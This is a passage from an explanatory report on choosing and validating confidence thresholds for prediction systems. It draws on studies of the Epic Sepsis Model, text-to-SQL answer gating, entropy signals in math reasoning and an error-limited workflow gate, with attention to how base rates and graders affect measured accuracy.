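Salem and colleagues tested weighting on both of their benchmark pairs. From MMLU-Pro to ARC, weighting raised Llama's coverage from 29% to 38%, far below the 70% reached using 500 graded answers. From Natural Questions to TriviaQA, neither weighting nor any other method accepted any answers.

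An operator can also combine these repairs by using weighting or a base-rate correction to choose a threshold from ungraded data, then certifying it on a fresh sample of graded answers. Because the search uses no grades, certifying a 5% error limit still takes at least 45 error-free answers, even if the operator considered a hundred thresholds.

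## Thresholds in deployed prediction systems

Hospitals have used fixed alert thresholds for years, and independent researchers have checked some of them against the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records. The software scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

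In sepsis prediction, a "positive" is a patient with sepsis, not a correct answer, and the base rate is the share of hospital stays in which sepsis occurs. Raising an alert corresponds to accepting an answer, so accepted accuracy is the share of alerts that are correct, which doctors call the positive predictive value.

### The first independent validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic, which developed the model, recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a hospital committee had chosen 6. The counts below are calculated from the published totals.

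| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospital stays. The model flagged 33% of those stays, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts concerned patients who had not already received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 alerts the model issued, correct or not.

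Jercich reported Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said that a threshold this low suited a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one, and that each health system had to set its own thresholds. It also argued that, in real-time use, the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

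The reply is right that one threshold cannot suit every user. But a higher threshold would have reduced the share of sepsis cases detected to below 33%, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

### What the sepsis rate explains

Most alerts were wrong partly because sepsis is uncommon. An alert at Michigan raised the odds of sepsis from about 1 to 14 to about 1 to 7, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. At that ratio, the sepsis rate would have had to be 34% for half of the alerts to be correct.

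Epic's sepsis model for children is a more extreme example. According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, sepsis occurred in only 189 of 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities. The model found 36% of the cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. By these figures, an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by roughly 27, far more than the adult model did at Michigan, yet its alerts were correct only a quarter as often. The base rate does not explain why the model missed 64% of the cases.

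It also doesn't explain the gap between Epic's AUROC and Michigan's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, study co-author Karandeep Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, based on billing codes.

### Scores that follow the doctor

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters by varying only which of each patient's scores they counted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, with a sepsis rate of 4.9%, and kept the threshold at 6. The share of other patients flagged is calculated from their rounded results.

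| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 21% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 19% | 5% |

The model flagged about a fifth of patients without sepsis in every row. But it flagged a much smaller share of patients with sepsis when the analysis stopped earlier, and before treatment began, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than one chosen at random.

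The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Signs of treatment came before the formal criteria were met in 85% of stays with sepsis. Stopping the analysis earlier also gives the model less data about each patient, which may explain some of the decline.

A threshold tuned on scores from the whole stay would therefore perform worse than expected at a hospital that wanted early warnings, even if its patients and sepsis rate stayed the same.

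### Nine hospitals, one model

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital from them:

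| Hospital | C | I | G | H | F | D | E | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The model ranked patients less accurately at hospitals where sepsis was more common. The correlation between the two rows is −0.80, but only −0.21 among the seven hospitals other than A and B.

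A higher sepsis rate cannot lower the AUROC by itself, so the rate probably reflects some other difference between the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other symptoms of very sick patients. If so, more of the patients without sepsis would have high scores, and a fixed threshold would raise more false alarms among them.

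### A second version, retrained at each site

In 2022, Epic released a version built from decision trees, which a hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. For each health system, they found the threshold that flagged 60% of sepsis cases. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often alerts would be correct if every system had a sepsis rate of 4%.

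| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | AUROC | Other patients flagged | Correct alerts | Correct alerts at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 18% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 28% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 36% |

Alerts were correct about equally often in Oregon and at Emory. Oregon's sepsis rate was nearly twice Emory's, but Emory's model made up for this by flagging half as many patients without sepsis. MetroHealth's model ranked patients best, but only a fifth of its alerts were correct because so few of its patients had sepsis.

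The thresholds range from 14 to 37, so retraining did not produce a score that means the same thing in every system. Retraining may have contributed to the differences, since it gave each system its own version of the model. The study did not test one system's threshold at another, but Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have raised more false alarms at a threshold of 14.

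The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases flagged to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

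The new version still did better than the original, whose alerts were correct between 7% and 14% of the time at the same four systems. It also seems to depend less on treatment, because its AUROC fell by only one to three points when Wong and colleagues ended the evaluation at the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

Epic cited this study in its reply to the review by Patel and colleagues, which found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said the reviewed studies mostly covered first-generation models and Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. The newer evidence supports the claim that the model has improved, but also shows why it still needs local validation after retraining.

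### One threshold, different patients and definitions

The retrained models differ, so three Boston-area hospitals that ran the new version without retraining it provide a better test of a fixed threshold. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for initial evaluation, to 31,951 stays at these hospitals.

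| Age | Sepsis rate | Sepsis patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 1% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

If only the sepsis rate had changed between the middle and oldest groups, the share of correct alerts would have risen from 16% to about 33%. Instead it fell to 14%, because the model flagged far more of the older patients who did not have sepsis. (The youngest group is less informative, with only 54 cases.)

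The same study shows that the result also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct. When each prediction was judged separately over the following eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct. The first method favours the model because it ignores false alarms raised more than eight hours before onset in patients who later developed sepsis.

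Changing the definition of sepsis also changes the results, much as the stricter grader did in the contract example. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) graded one model against three established definitions, using 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They had trained the model on the first definition. In the table, "precision" means the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how often alerts are correct across all thresholds.

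| Definition | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public-health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its precision was lower than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. The base rate doesn't explain why precision was lowest under Adult Sepsis Event, since more patients met that definition than met SEP-1.

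### What live use reveals and what it hides

Live records contain the real mix of patients, which a benchmark can only imitate, and show how a model behaves over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that performance can drift as populations, treatments and record-keeping change, and that researchers have documented such drift in calibration. Dutta and colleagues compared results week by week and detected no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

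Outcomes can arrive too late for an operator to react. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This works only while the relationship between the two outcomes stays the same.

A harder problem is that staff respond to alerts and so change the outcomes used to judge those alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts both can help get a patient recorded as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. If a patient with sepsis gets no alert and nobody tests or treats them, the lack of an alert looks correct too. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have inflated the new version's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis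 rates after its launch, which is reassuring, although extra diagnoses could have offset prevented cases.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that successful treatment has the opposite effect. If an alert leads staff to prevent the predicted harm, the records show a false alarm. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes the rollout at 11 hospitals of another Epic score, which predicts when patients will deteriorate. The share of high-risk stays that rapid response teams attended rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Someone who counted a high-risk warning as correct only if the patient died would conclude that the score had become less accurate.

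We can't conclude from those figures that the alerts saved lives, because other parts of care may have changed too. The evidence on sepsis has the same weakness. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study that found 44% lower odds of sepsis-related death in hospital after alerts began, but warn that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. A controlled comparison would require showing alerts for some patients or wards, chosen at random, and withholding them for others. Running a model silently, as Dutta and Tuttle did, keeps its alerts from affecting the outcomes, but researchers can't learn from it how staff would respond to them.

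The records for a gate on written answers can have similar gaps. If the company in the contract example reviews the 36 withheld answers but never checks the 64 accepted ones, it finds the 22 errors it stopped and none of the 8 it let through. If employees happen to notice half of those 8, the accepted answers will appear to be 94% accurate instead of 87.5%. If the company discards the withheld answers unread, it cannot tell how many were correct. Grading a random sample from each group would let the company estimate both error rates.

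The Epic models use structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis predictors that use language models to read clinical notes, but they did not evaluate one. None of these hospital studies measures the base rate and accepted accuracy of a language model's answers in live use. They show that a fixed threshold can fail in deployment for several reasons at once, but not how large the errors would be for a gate on a language model.

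## Pre-registered replications of confidence signals on new data

Researchers got very different results for the same sepsis model depending on which scores they counted and how they defined sepsis. Researchers who make such choices after seeing the results can favour a signal without meaning to. Trying many signals or thresholds adds to the risk, because one may look useful by luck, and readers who hear only about that one will mistake it for a discovery.

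Pre-registration guards against this. Researchers write down their hypotheses, analysis and success criteria before they see the test data. They deposit the plan where they can't change it unnoticed, ideally in a public registry that records the date. They can also publish a hash of the scoring code, which is a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the code. Results that follow the plan are confirmatory, and all others are exploratory.

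### A gate for database queries

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, pre-registered a test of the confidence gate in a commercial text-to-SQL system. The gate shows answers that score at least 0.80 (PASS), adds a warning to those from 0.60 up to 0.80 (FLAG), and withholds the rest (ABSTAIN). The system's designers had chosen the score's weights and thresholds by judgement.

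Venkat and Anjali first tried the original score on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about 11 databases, with GPT-5.1 writing the queries. The AUROC was only 0.62, and the gate withheld 36% of correct answers. The score was the lower of two numbers, agreement among five samples and a checklist score. Nearly all of its ability to rank answers came from agreement, but the checklist score fell to zero if the answer contained any claim that the data did not support. Often the result was right and the unsupported claim was in commentary that the system's prompt required.

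The original score did much better on artificial errors than on the model's own. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, and the score withheld 70% to 100% of each kind. It withheld only 44% of the wrong answers the model produced itself.

They then wrote a simpler rule. The model answers each question five times, and the user sees the first answer. The score is the share of the five query results that match the first one, counting the first itself. If three of the other four match, the score is 0.8 and the answer passes. Checks can only lower the score. The gate withholds the answer if the checks find a missing table, a faulty join or a placeholder code returned as a real value. Lesser problems, such as a number in the text that appears nowhere in the results, turn a PASS into a FLAG.

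On 29 September 2026, Venkat and Anjali froze the rule's code, its thresholds and four hypotheses, before generating any answers for Spider, a benchmark of 1,034 questions about 20 other databases. They tested the rule on Spider in October.

| Hypothesis | Result on Spider | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new rule ranks answers better than the original score | AUROC of 0.725 against 0.566 | Held |
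| It withholds fewer correct answers, and its PASS answers are at most 2 points less accurate | 8.8% withheld against 49.0%; accuracy of 95.7% against 93.9% | Held |
| Answers with an empty result are right at least 30 points less often than answers overall | 73.0% against 92.6% | Failed |
| AUROC rises from the original score to agreement alone, the new rule, and the new rule with an empty-result check | 0.566, 0.749, 0.725, 0.767 | Wrong order |

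The first result is clear, with a 95% interval of 0.097 to 0.221 for the improvement. Venkat and Anjali acknowledge that the test was fairly easy. They had already found the fault in the original score and were mainly testing whether it would recur.

The second result is partly due to the new rule being more lenient, since it also withheld fewer wrong answers (36%, against 55% for the original score). They estimate that if the original score had withheld only 36% of wrong answers, it would still have withheld about 31% of correct ones.

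The fourth result casts doubt on the value of the extra checks. Agreement alone had a higher AUROC than the full rule, although there is too little data to rank the three agreement-based rules reliably. On Spider, the checks moved 166 answers from PASS to a lower category, and 157 of those were correct. The nine incorrect answers went to FLAG, so users would still have seen them, with a warning.

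### Why the accepted answers became more accurate

The new rule's AUROC was 0.730 on BIRD and 0.725 on Spider. Venkat and Anjali had designed the rule using the BIRD answers, so a larger drop would have been unsurprising. Accuracy among PASS answers rose from 83.6% on BIRD to 95.7% on Spider, but this does not by itself show that the gate worked better on Spider.

In the next table, PASS counts as acceptance. The acceptance rates and likelihood ratios are calculated from the published counts and percentages. The second BIRD run used new answers and the same software as the Spider test.

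| | BIRD, first run | BIRD, second run | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 72.9% | 82.5% | 92.6% |
| Correct answers accepted | 71% | 64% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 38% | 24% | 42% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Accepted accuracy | 83.6% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

Spider has 910 correct answers and 73 wrong ones, so the base-rate odds of a correct answer are 12.5 to 1. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio from the first BIRD run gives predicted odds of 23.6 to 1, or an accuracy of 95.9%. The actual accuracy is 95.7%, so the higher base rate explains the whole rise.

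The original score is an even clearer example. The accuracy of its PASS answers rose from 77.9% on BIRD to 93.9% on Spider, while its AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.566, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An operator who judged the score by that accuracy would have thought it had improved by 16 points.

The new gate may be worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones on Spider than on the second BIRD run. If its likelihood ratio had stayed at the 2.6 measured on that run, accuracy on Spider would have been 97.0%, more than a point above the actual figure. But Spider has few wrong answers, so the comparison is imprecise. Rough 95% intervals for the likelihood ratios are 2.1 to 3.3 for the second BIRD run and 1.4 to 2.3 for Spider, and both would be wider if they accounted for errors shared by questions about the same database.

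The gate also helps an operator less than 95.7% might suggest. Showing every answer without a warning would give an error rate of 7.4%. The gate lowers this to 4.3% among PASS answers, but about a quarter of all answers do not pass.

### An empty result means different things

On BIRD, a query that ran without an error but returned no rows was a strong sign of a mistake. Only 6.5% of such answers were right in the first run and 3.2% in the second. On Spider, 73.0% of the 37 answers with empty results were right.

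We can check whether the base rate explains this difference. In the first BIRD run, the odds of being right were 2.7 to 1 for all answers and 0.07 to 1 for those with an empty result, so an empty result multiplied the odds by about 0.026. Applying the same multiplier to Spider's overall odds of 12.5 to 1 gives 0.32 to 1, so 24% of the Spider answers with an empty result would have been right. The same calculation with the second BIRD run gives only 8%.

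The observed 73% is far above both predictions, and even with only 37 answers, its 95% interval runs from about 57% to 85%. So the meaning of an empty result must have changed between the two benchmarks. Venkat and Anjali have not established why, but they suggest that some Spider questions may have no matching records in Spider's small databases, which would make an empty result the right answer. The model that graded the answers may also have accepted an empty result whenever the reference result was empty too.

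An empty result was still a warning sign on Spider, but a weaker one than on BIRD. It cut the odds of being right by a factor of about 5, compared with about 40 and 140 in the two BIRD runs. The frozen rule with the empty-result check moved another 28 answers from PASS to FLAG, nine of them wrong, which raised the accuracy of PASS answers from 95.7% to 96.8%. Withholding every answer with an empty result would have done more harm, since it would have blocked 27 correct answers to stop 10 wrong ones.

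The pre-registered criterion depended on the base rate. It required answers with an empty result to be right 30 points less often than average. To meet it, their odds of being right would have to be divided by about 3.6 at the base rate of the first BIRD run, but by about 7.4 on Spider. The signal measured on Spider would have met the criterion at BIRD's lower base rate, so the "failed" verdict is weaker evidence that the signal changed than the comparison of odds is.

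### The same answers under different graders

Venkat and Anjali graded the answers with a language model, GPT-5.4. After the first BIRD run they lost their software, including the grading prompt, and had to rebuild it. When they regraded the original BIRD answers with the rebuilt grader, the base rate rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, although the answers and their scores had not changed.

Both graders gave a verdict on 1,430 answers. The second changed 114 of these from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, which raised the share marked right by almost seven percentage points. It also excluded 85 answers that the first had graded, mostly as wrong, and exclusions like these can raise a base rate even when no verdict changes.

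The rebuilt grader also scored the Spider answers, so about half of the apparent 20-point difference between the benchmarks came from the grading. An operator who compared 72.9% with 92.6% would overestimate how much easier Spider is for this model.

Under the benchmarks' own grading rule, which requires the same result as the reference query, only 54% of BIRD answers and 69% of Spider answers are correct. Venkat and Anjali consider this rule too strict for their application because it rejects 0.83 where the reference has 83% and relies on reference queries that are sometimes wrong.

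The choice of grader can also change which signal seems best. After a reviewer asked for a comparison, Venkat and Anjali prompted GPT-5.1 to estimate the probability that each of its own answers was right. On Spider, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.805 with the model-graded labels, compared with 0.749 for agreement alone. When the benchmark's own rule supplied the labels, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.605, below the 0.639 for agreement. GPT-5.1 and the grader come from the same company and may have similar tendencies, so some of the estimates' advantage may depend on the grader.

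A second opinion from another company's model helped more consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, and Venkat and Anjali used its agreement or disagreement to break ties in the scores. AUROC rose by 0.052 with the model-graded labels and by 0.025 with the strict rule. The pre-registered plan included neither this test nor the judge.

### How much the registration guarantees

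The hash confirms that the rule's code, thresholds and exclusion rule did not change before the Spider test. It does not cover the prompts or the software that generated and graded the answers, because Venkat and Anjali rebuilt these after freezing the plan. They recorded the plan in a private repository and made its history public a month later, so readers have no independent proof of the date.

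They had also decided in advance that a test with fewer than 100 wrong answers would be too imprecise, and Spider had only 73. Two human graders have checked only ten answers. They agreed with each other and with the model on all ten, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate.

Venkat and Anjali founded and work for the company that sells the system, but they published results unfavorable to both their original score and their revised checks. The study tests one answering model on two public benchmarks, so it doesn't show how the gate would perform on a customer's own records.

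### An entropy signal for mathematical reasoning

A different kind of replication takes a signal that someone else has proposed. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, introduced a signal for problems that a model solves step by step. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, which software divides into steps.
2. From the end of each step, the model finishes the problem five times.
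3. The software calculates the entropy of the five final answers. It is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if one differs, and 0.95 if three agree and the other two each give a different answer.
4. The solution counts as monotone if entropy never rises from one step to the next, apart from a tolerance of 0.01.

A solution with entropies of 0.95, 0.50 and 0 is monotone, but one with the same values in the order 0.50, 0.95 and 0 is not, although both end in full agreement. A gate based on this flag would accept only monotone solutions. Computing the signal takes about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth of the number needed to generate 40 full solutions and compare their answers.

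Zhao first tested the signal with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Solutions with a monotone fall in entropy were right 69% of the time, and the others 47%. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06). Zhao concluded that the shape of the path matters, not the size of the drop.

On all 1,319 GSM8K problems, 93% of monotone solutions and 82% of the others were right. The gap fell from 22 points to 11.5 because the base rate rose from 63% to about 90%, which left less room for a difference in percentage points. The odds ratio between monotone and other solutions rose from 2.5 to about 3.1, so the effect was no weaker by that measure.

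Such a large change in the base rate is odd, since the 300 problems were a random sample from the same benchmark and Zhao used the same model. Chance would explain only a few points, so the generation or grading must have differed between the two runs.

### The reproduction on four models

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated Zhao's test on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Cochran used Qwen2.5-7B again and added Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long solutions of its reasoning model R1. He publicly registered the plan on the Open Science Framework on 29 August 2026, before running any confirmatory tests. The next table shows the results, with the accuracies of monotone and other solutions calculated from the published gaps.

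| Model and benchmark | Base rate | Share monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, others | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 85% | 56% | 89% | 79% | 9.6 | 2.08 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 51% | 15% | 74% | 46% | 27.5 | 3.27 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 47% | 69% | 53% | 32% | 20.7 | 2.37 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 9% | 30% | 14% | 6% | 7.5 | 2.39 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 79% | 51% | 90% | 68% | 21.9 | 4.22 |
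| Llama, MATH-500 | 31% | 16% | 49% | 27% | 21.9 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek distilled, GSM8K | 34% | 1.3% | 82% | 33% | 48.9 | 9.30 |
| DeepSeek distilled, MATH-500 | 23% | 0.6% | 33% | 23% | 10.0 | 1.64 |

The main hypothesis was that monotone solutions from Qwen would be more accurate on both benchmarks, and it held. The accuracy gaps are close to the 11.5 and 33.3 points that Zhao found for Qwen on the full benchmarks. Monotone solutions were also more accurate in all four tests with Mistral and Llama.

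Mistral's two rows show how the base rate distorts the accuracy gap between monotone and non-monotone solutions. The gap is nearly three times as large on GSM8K as on MATH-500, yet the odds ratios are almost the same. Only 6% of non-monotone solutions on MATH-500 are right, so multiplying their odds by 2.37, the odds ratio on GSM8K, raises accuracy only to 14%. The odds ratios are so close partly by luck, because Mistral solved only 39 of the MATH-500 problems and the 95% interval for the MATH-500 odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.6.

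Llama's rows show the reverse, with a gap of 21.9 points on both benchmarks but an odds ratio of 4.22 on GSM8K and 2.57 on MATH-500. The gaps alone suggest that the signal transferred perfectly for Llama and poorly for Mistral, while the odds ratios suggest the opposite.

The odds ratio can stay constant even when more than the base rate changes. For Mistral, the flag accepts 79% of correct solutions and 61% of wrong ones on GSM8K, but only 49% and 28% on MATH-500. A change in the base rate alone would have left both acceptance rates unchanged. A gate that accepted monotone solutions would therefore have much lower coverage on the harder benchmark, and its operator could not predict that coverage from the base rate.

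### The size of the drop

Cochran also registered the hypothesis that the total drop in entropy would be almost unrelated to correctness, with a rank correlation between −0.10 and 0.10. The hypothesis held for Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K but failed in the other four tests with ordinary models. On MATH-500, the correlation was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.37 for Llama. Zhao had reported the near-zero correlation only for Qwen on GSM8K, and Cochran confirmed that result.

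The next table shows this correlation and the AUROC of three signals. The number of rises is how many times entropy went up, so it is zero for a monotone solution. Final entropy measures only the disagreement after the last step that produced an answer.

| Model and benchmark | Correlation of total drop | AUROC, monotone flag | AUROC, number of rises | AUROC, final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
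| Qwen, GSM8K | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek distilled, GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek distilled, MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

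Final entropy ranks solutions better than the monotone flag in every test, and better than the number of rises in all but one. Some of its advantage over the flag arises because a yes-or-no flag can't rank solutions within either of its two groups. But the number of rises takes several values and still usually does worse. Cochran suggests that the model's final certainty matters more than whether its uncertainty fell steadily. The AUROC comparison was not part of the registered plan.

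This could also explain why the size of the drop matters only on some benchmarks. On an easy problem, the model may consistently give the right answer from the first step, so entropy starts near zero and can't fall much. On hard problems, entropy usually starts high, so the size of the drop depends mostly on whether it ends low. Cochran did not test this explanation.

Final entropy did well partly because of how he graded the solutions. He took the most common of the last five answers as the model's answer, and final entropy measures disagreement among those same five. In a follow-up on 100 MATH-500 problems, he graded the answer in the original solution instead. The AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and the results for the flag and the number of rises did not change.

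### A flag that almost never fires

The distilled DeepSeek model produced monotone solutions for 17 of 1,319 GSM8K problems and 3 of 500 MATH-500 problems. A gate that accepted 56% of Qwen's answers on GSM8K would accept about 1% of this model's, so an operator would have to send nearly all of them to review. The 48.9-point accuracy gap on GSM8K is the largest in the study, but it depends on only 17 monotone solutions.

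The model writes long solutions, so there are more steps at which entropy can rise. The number of rises remained a weak signal in both tests, so an operator could at least choose a more lenient threshold for it, which isn't possible with the yes-or-no flag.

Cochran attributes the model's low accuracy on GSM8K, 34%, to a 600-token limit that cut off many solutions. The limit can explain only part of the errors, because it cut off 18% of this model's solutions in a sample of 50 GSM8K problems, while 66% of its answers in the full test were wrong. Grading the last five short completions instead of the solution may also have contributed, but either way the 34% base rate reflects the test procedure as well as the model.

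### Departures from the original method

Zhao's paper has no accompanying code, so Cochran rebuilt the method from the paper's description. His version differs in seven ways, including how randomly the model writes its solutions, the rule for dividing them into steps, and a cap of eight steps. These differences make the similar results for the monotone flag more impressive, but they make it harder to tell whether the signal or the procedure caused the new results for the size of the drop.

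One difference was a mismatch, made by mistake, between the prompt and the software. The model was instructed to put each step on its own line, but the software split solutions only at blank lines. Mistral often started new lines as instructed without leaving blank ones, so the software treated many of its solutions as a single step. The plan excluded problems with fewer than two usable steps, which removed 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems but only 2% of Qwen's.

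Cochran ruled out truncated solutions as the cause of the correlation on MATH-500. The token limit had cut off 36% of Qwen's solutions, and unfinished solutions might be both uncertain and wrong. When he raised the limit so that only 3% were cut off, the correlation became slightly stronger.

Cochran's frozen code departed from his registered plan. He had planned to compare the monotone flag with a filter that combined the number of rises with agreement at the last step, with both accepting the same share of answers. The code let the filter accept more, and the results were inconclusive. After he made the shares equal, the filter met its criterion for Qwen on both benchmarks. This result is less secure than the others because he decided how to handle tied scores after discovering the problem. He also ran each main test only once, although the plan included repeat runs. In Zhao's repeats on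 the smaller GSM8K sample, the gap ranged from 5 to 14 points.

### A registered error limit

The entropy study had no target error rate, but *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) registered one for a small model that makes workflow decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. The gate had to keep the error rate among the decisions it accepted at or below 10% and escalate the rest to a stronger judge. A decision counted as correct if it matched the label from another language model.

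Nandakishore calibrated the scores on 1,000 decisions, tested 12 thresholds, and chose the lowest one that kept the error rate within the limit. The error rate was 9.2% on those decisions but 14.0% on another 1,000 from the same benchmark. For a version of the model that he trained himself, it rose from 8.7% to 10.3%, so both error rates on the new decisions exceeded the limit.

A change in the base rate can't explain the first miss, since the rate was 77% on the source decisions and 76% on the new ones. The likelihood ratio, however, fell from about 2.9 to 1.9. In a later analysis, Nandakishore traced the drop to his using the same 1,000 decisions both to calibrate and to choose the threshold. The flexible calibration curve had overfitted those decisions, which made the gate look more accurate than it was. Requiring an upper confidence bound below 10% would have given a stricter threshold,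 with an error rate of 10.1% on the new decisions and coverage of 53% instead of 67%.

The gate still did better than chance. If the stronger judge corrected every escalated decision, 90.6% of all decisions would be right, 6.5 percentage points more than if the gate had escalated the same number at random. Nandakishore had no such judge to test, so this figure is a best case.

He has no ties to the publishers of the model or the benchmark. Language-model agents ran the experiments under his direction. He ran the model once on all the test cases before freezing the plan, but he had not yet fitted any calibration or threshold.

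He also tested the model on 120 claims he had written himself about documents, which was not part of the registered plan. Its accuracy was 62% and its AUROC was 0.59. None of the 12 thresholds met the 10% limit while still accepting any answers.

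## What a held-out replication can establish

A successful replication is evidence only that a result holds across whatever changed between the first test and the second. Nandakishore's gate exceeded its error limit on new decisions from the same benchmark, which was enough to show that the original estimate was too optimistic. If the gate had met the limit, we still would not have known how it performs on other benchmarks.

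### What is new in the test

| What is new | What a success supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Answers held back by a random split | The rule does not merely fit the answers used to tune it | Anything that the whole dataset shares |
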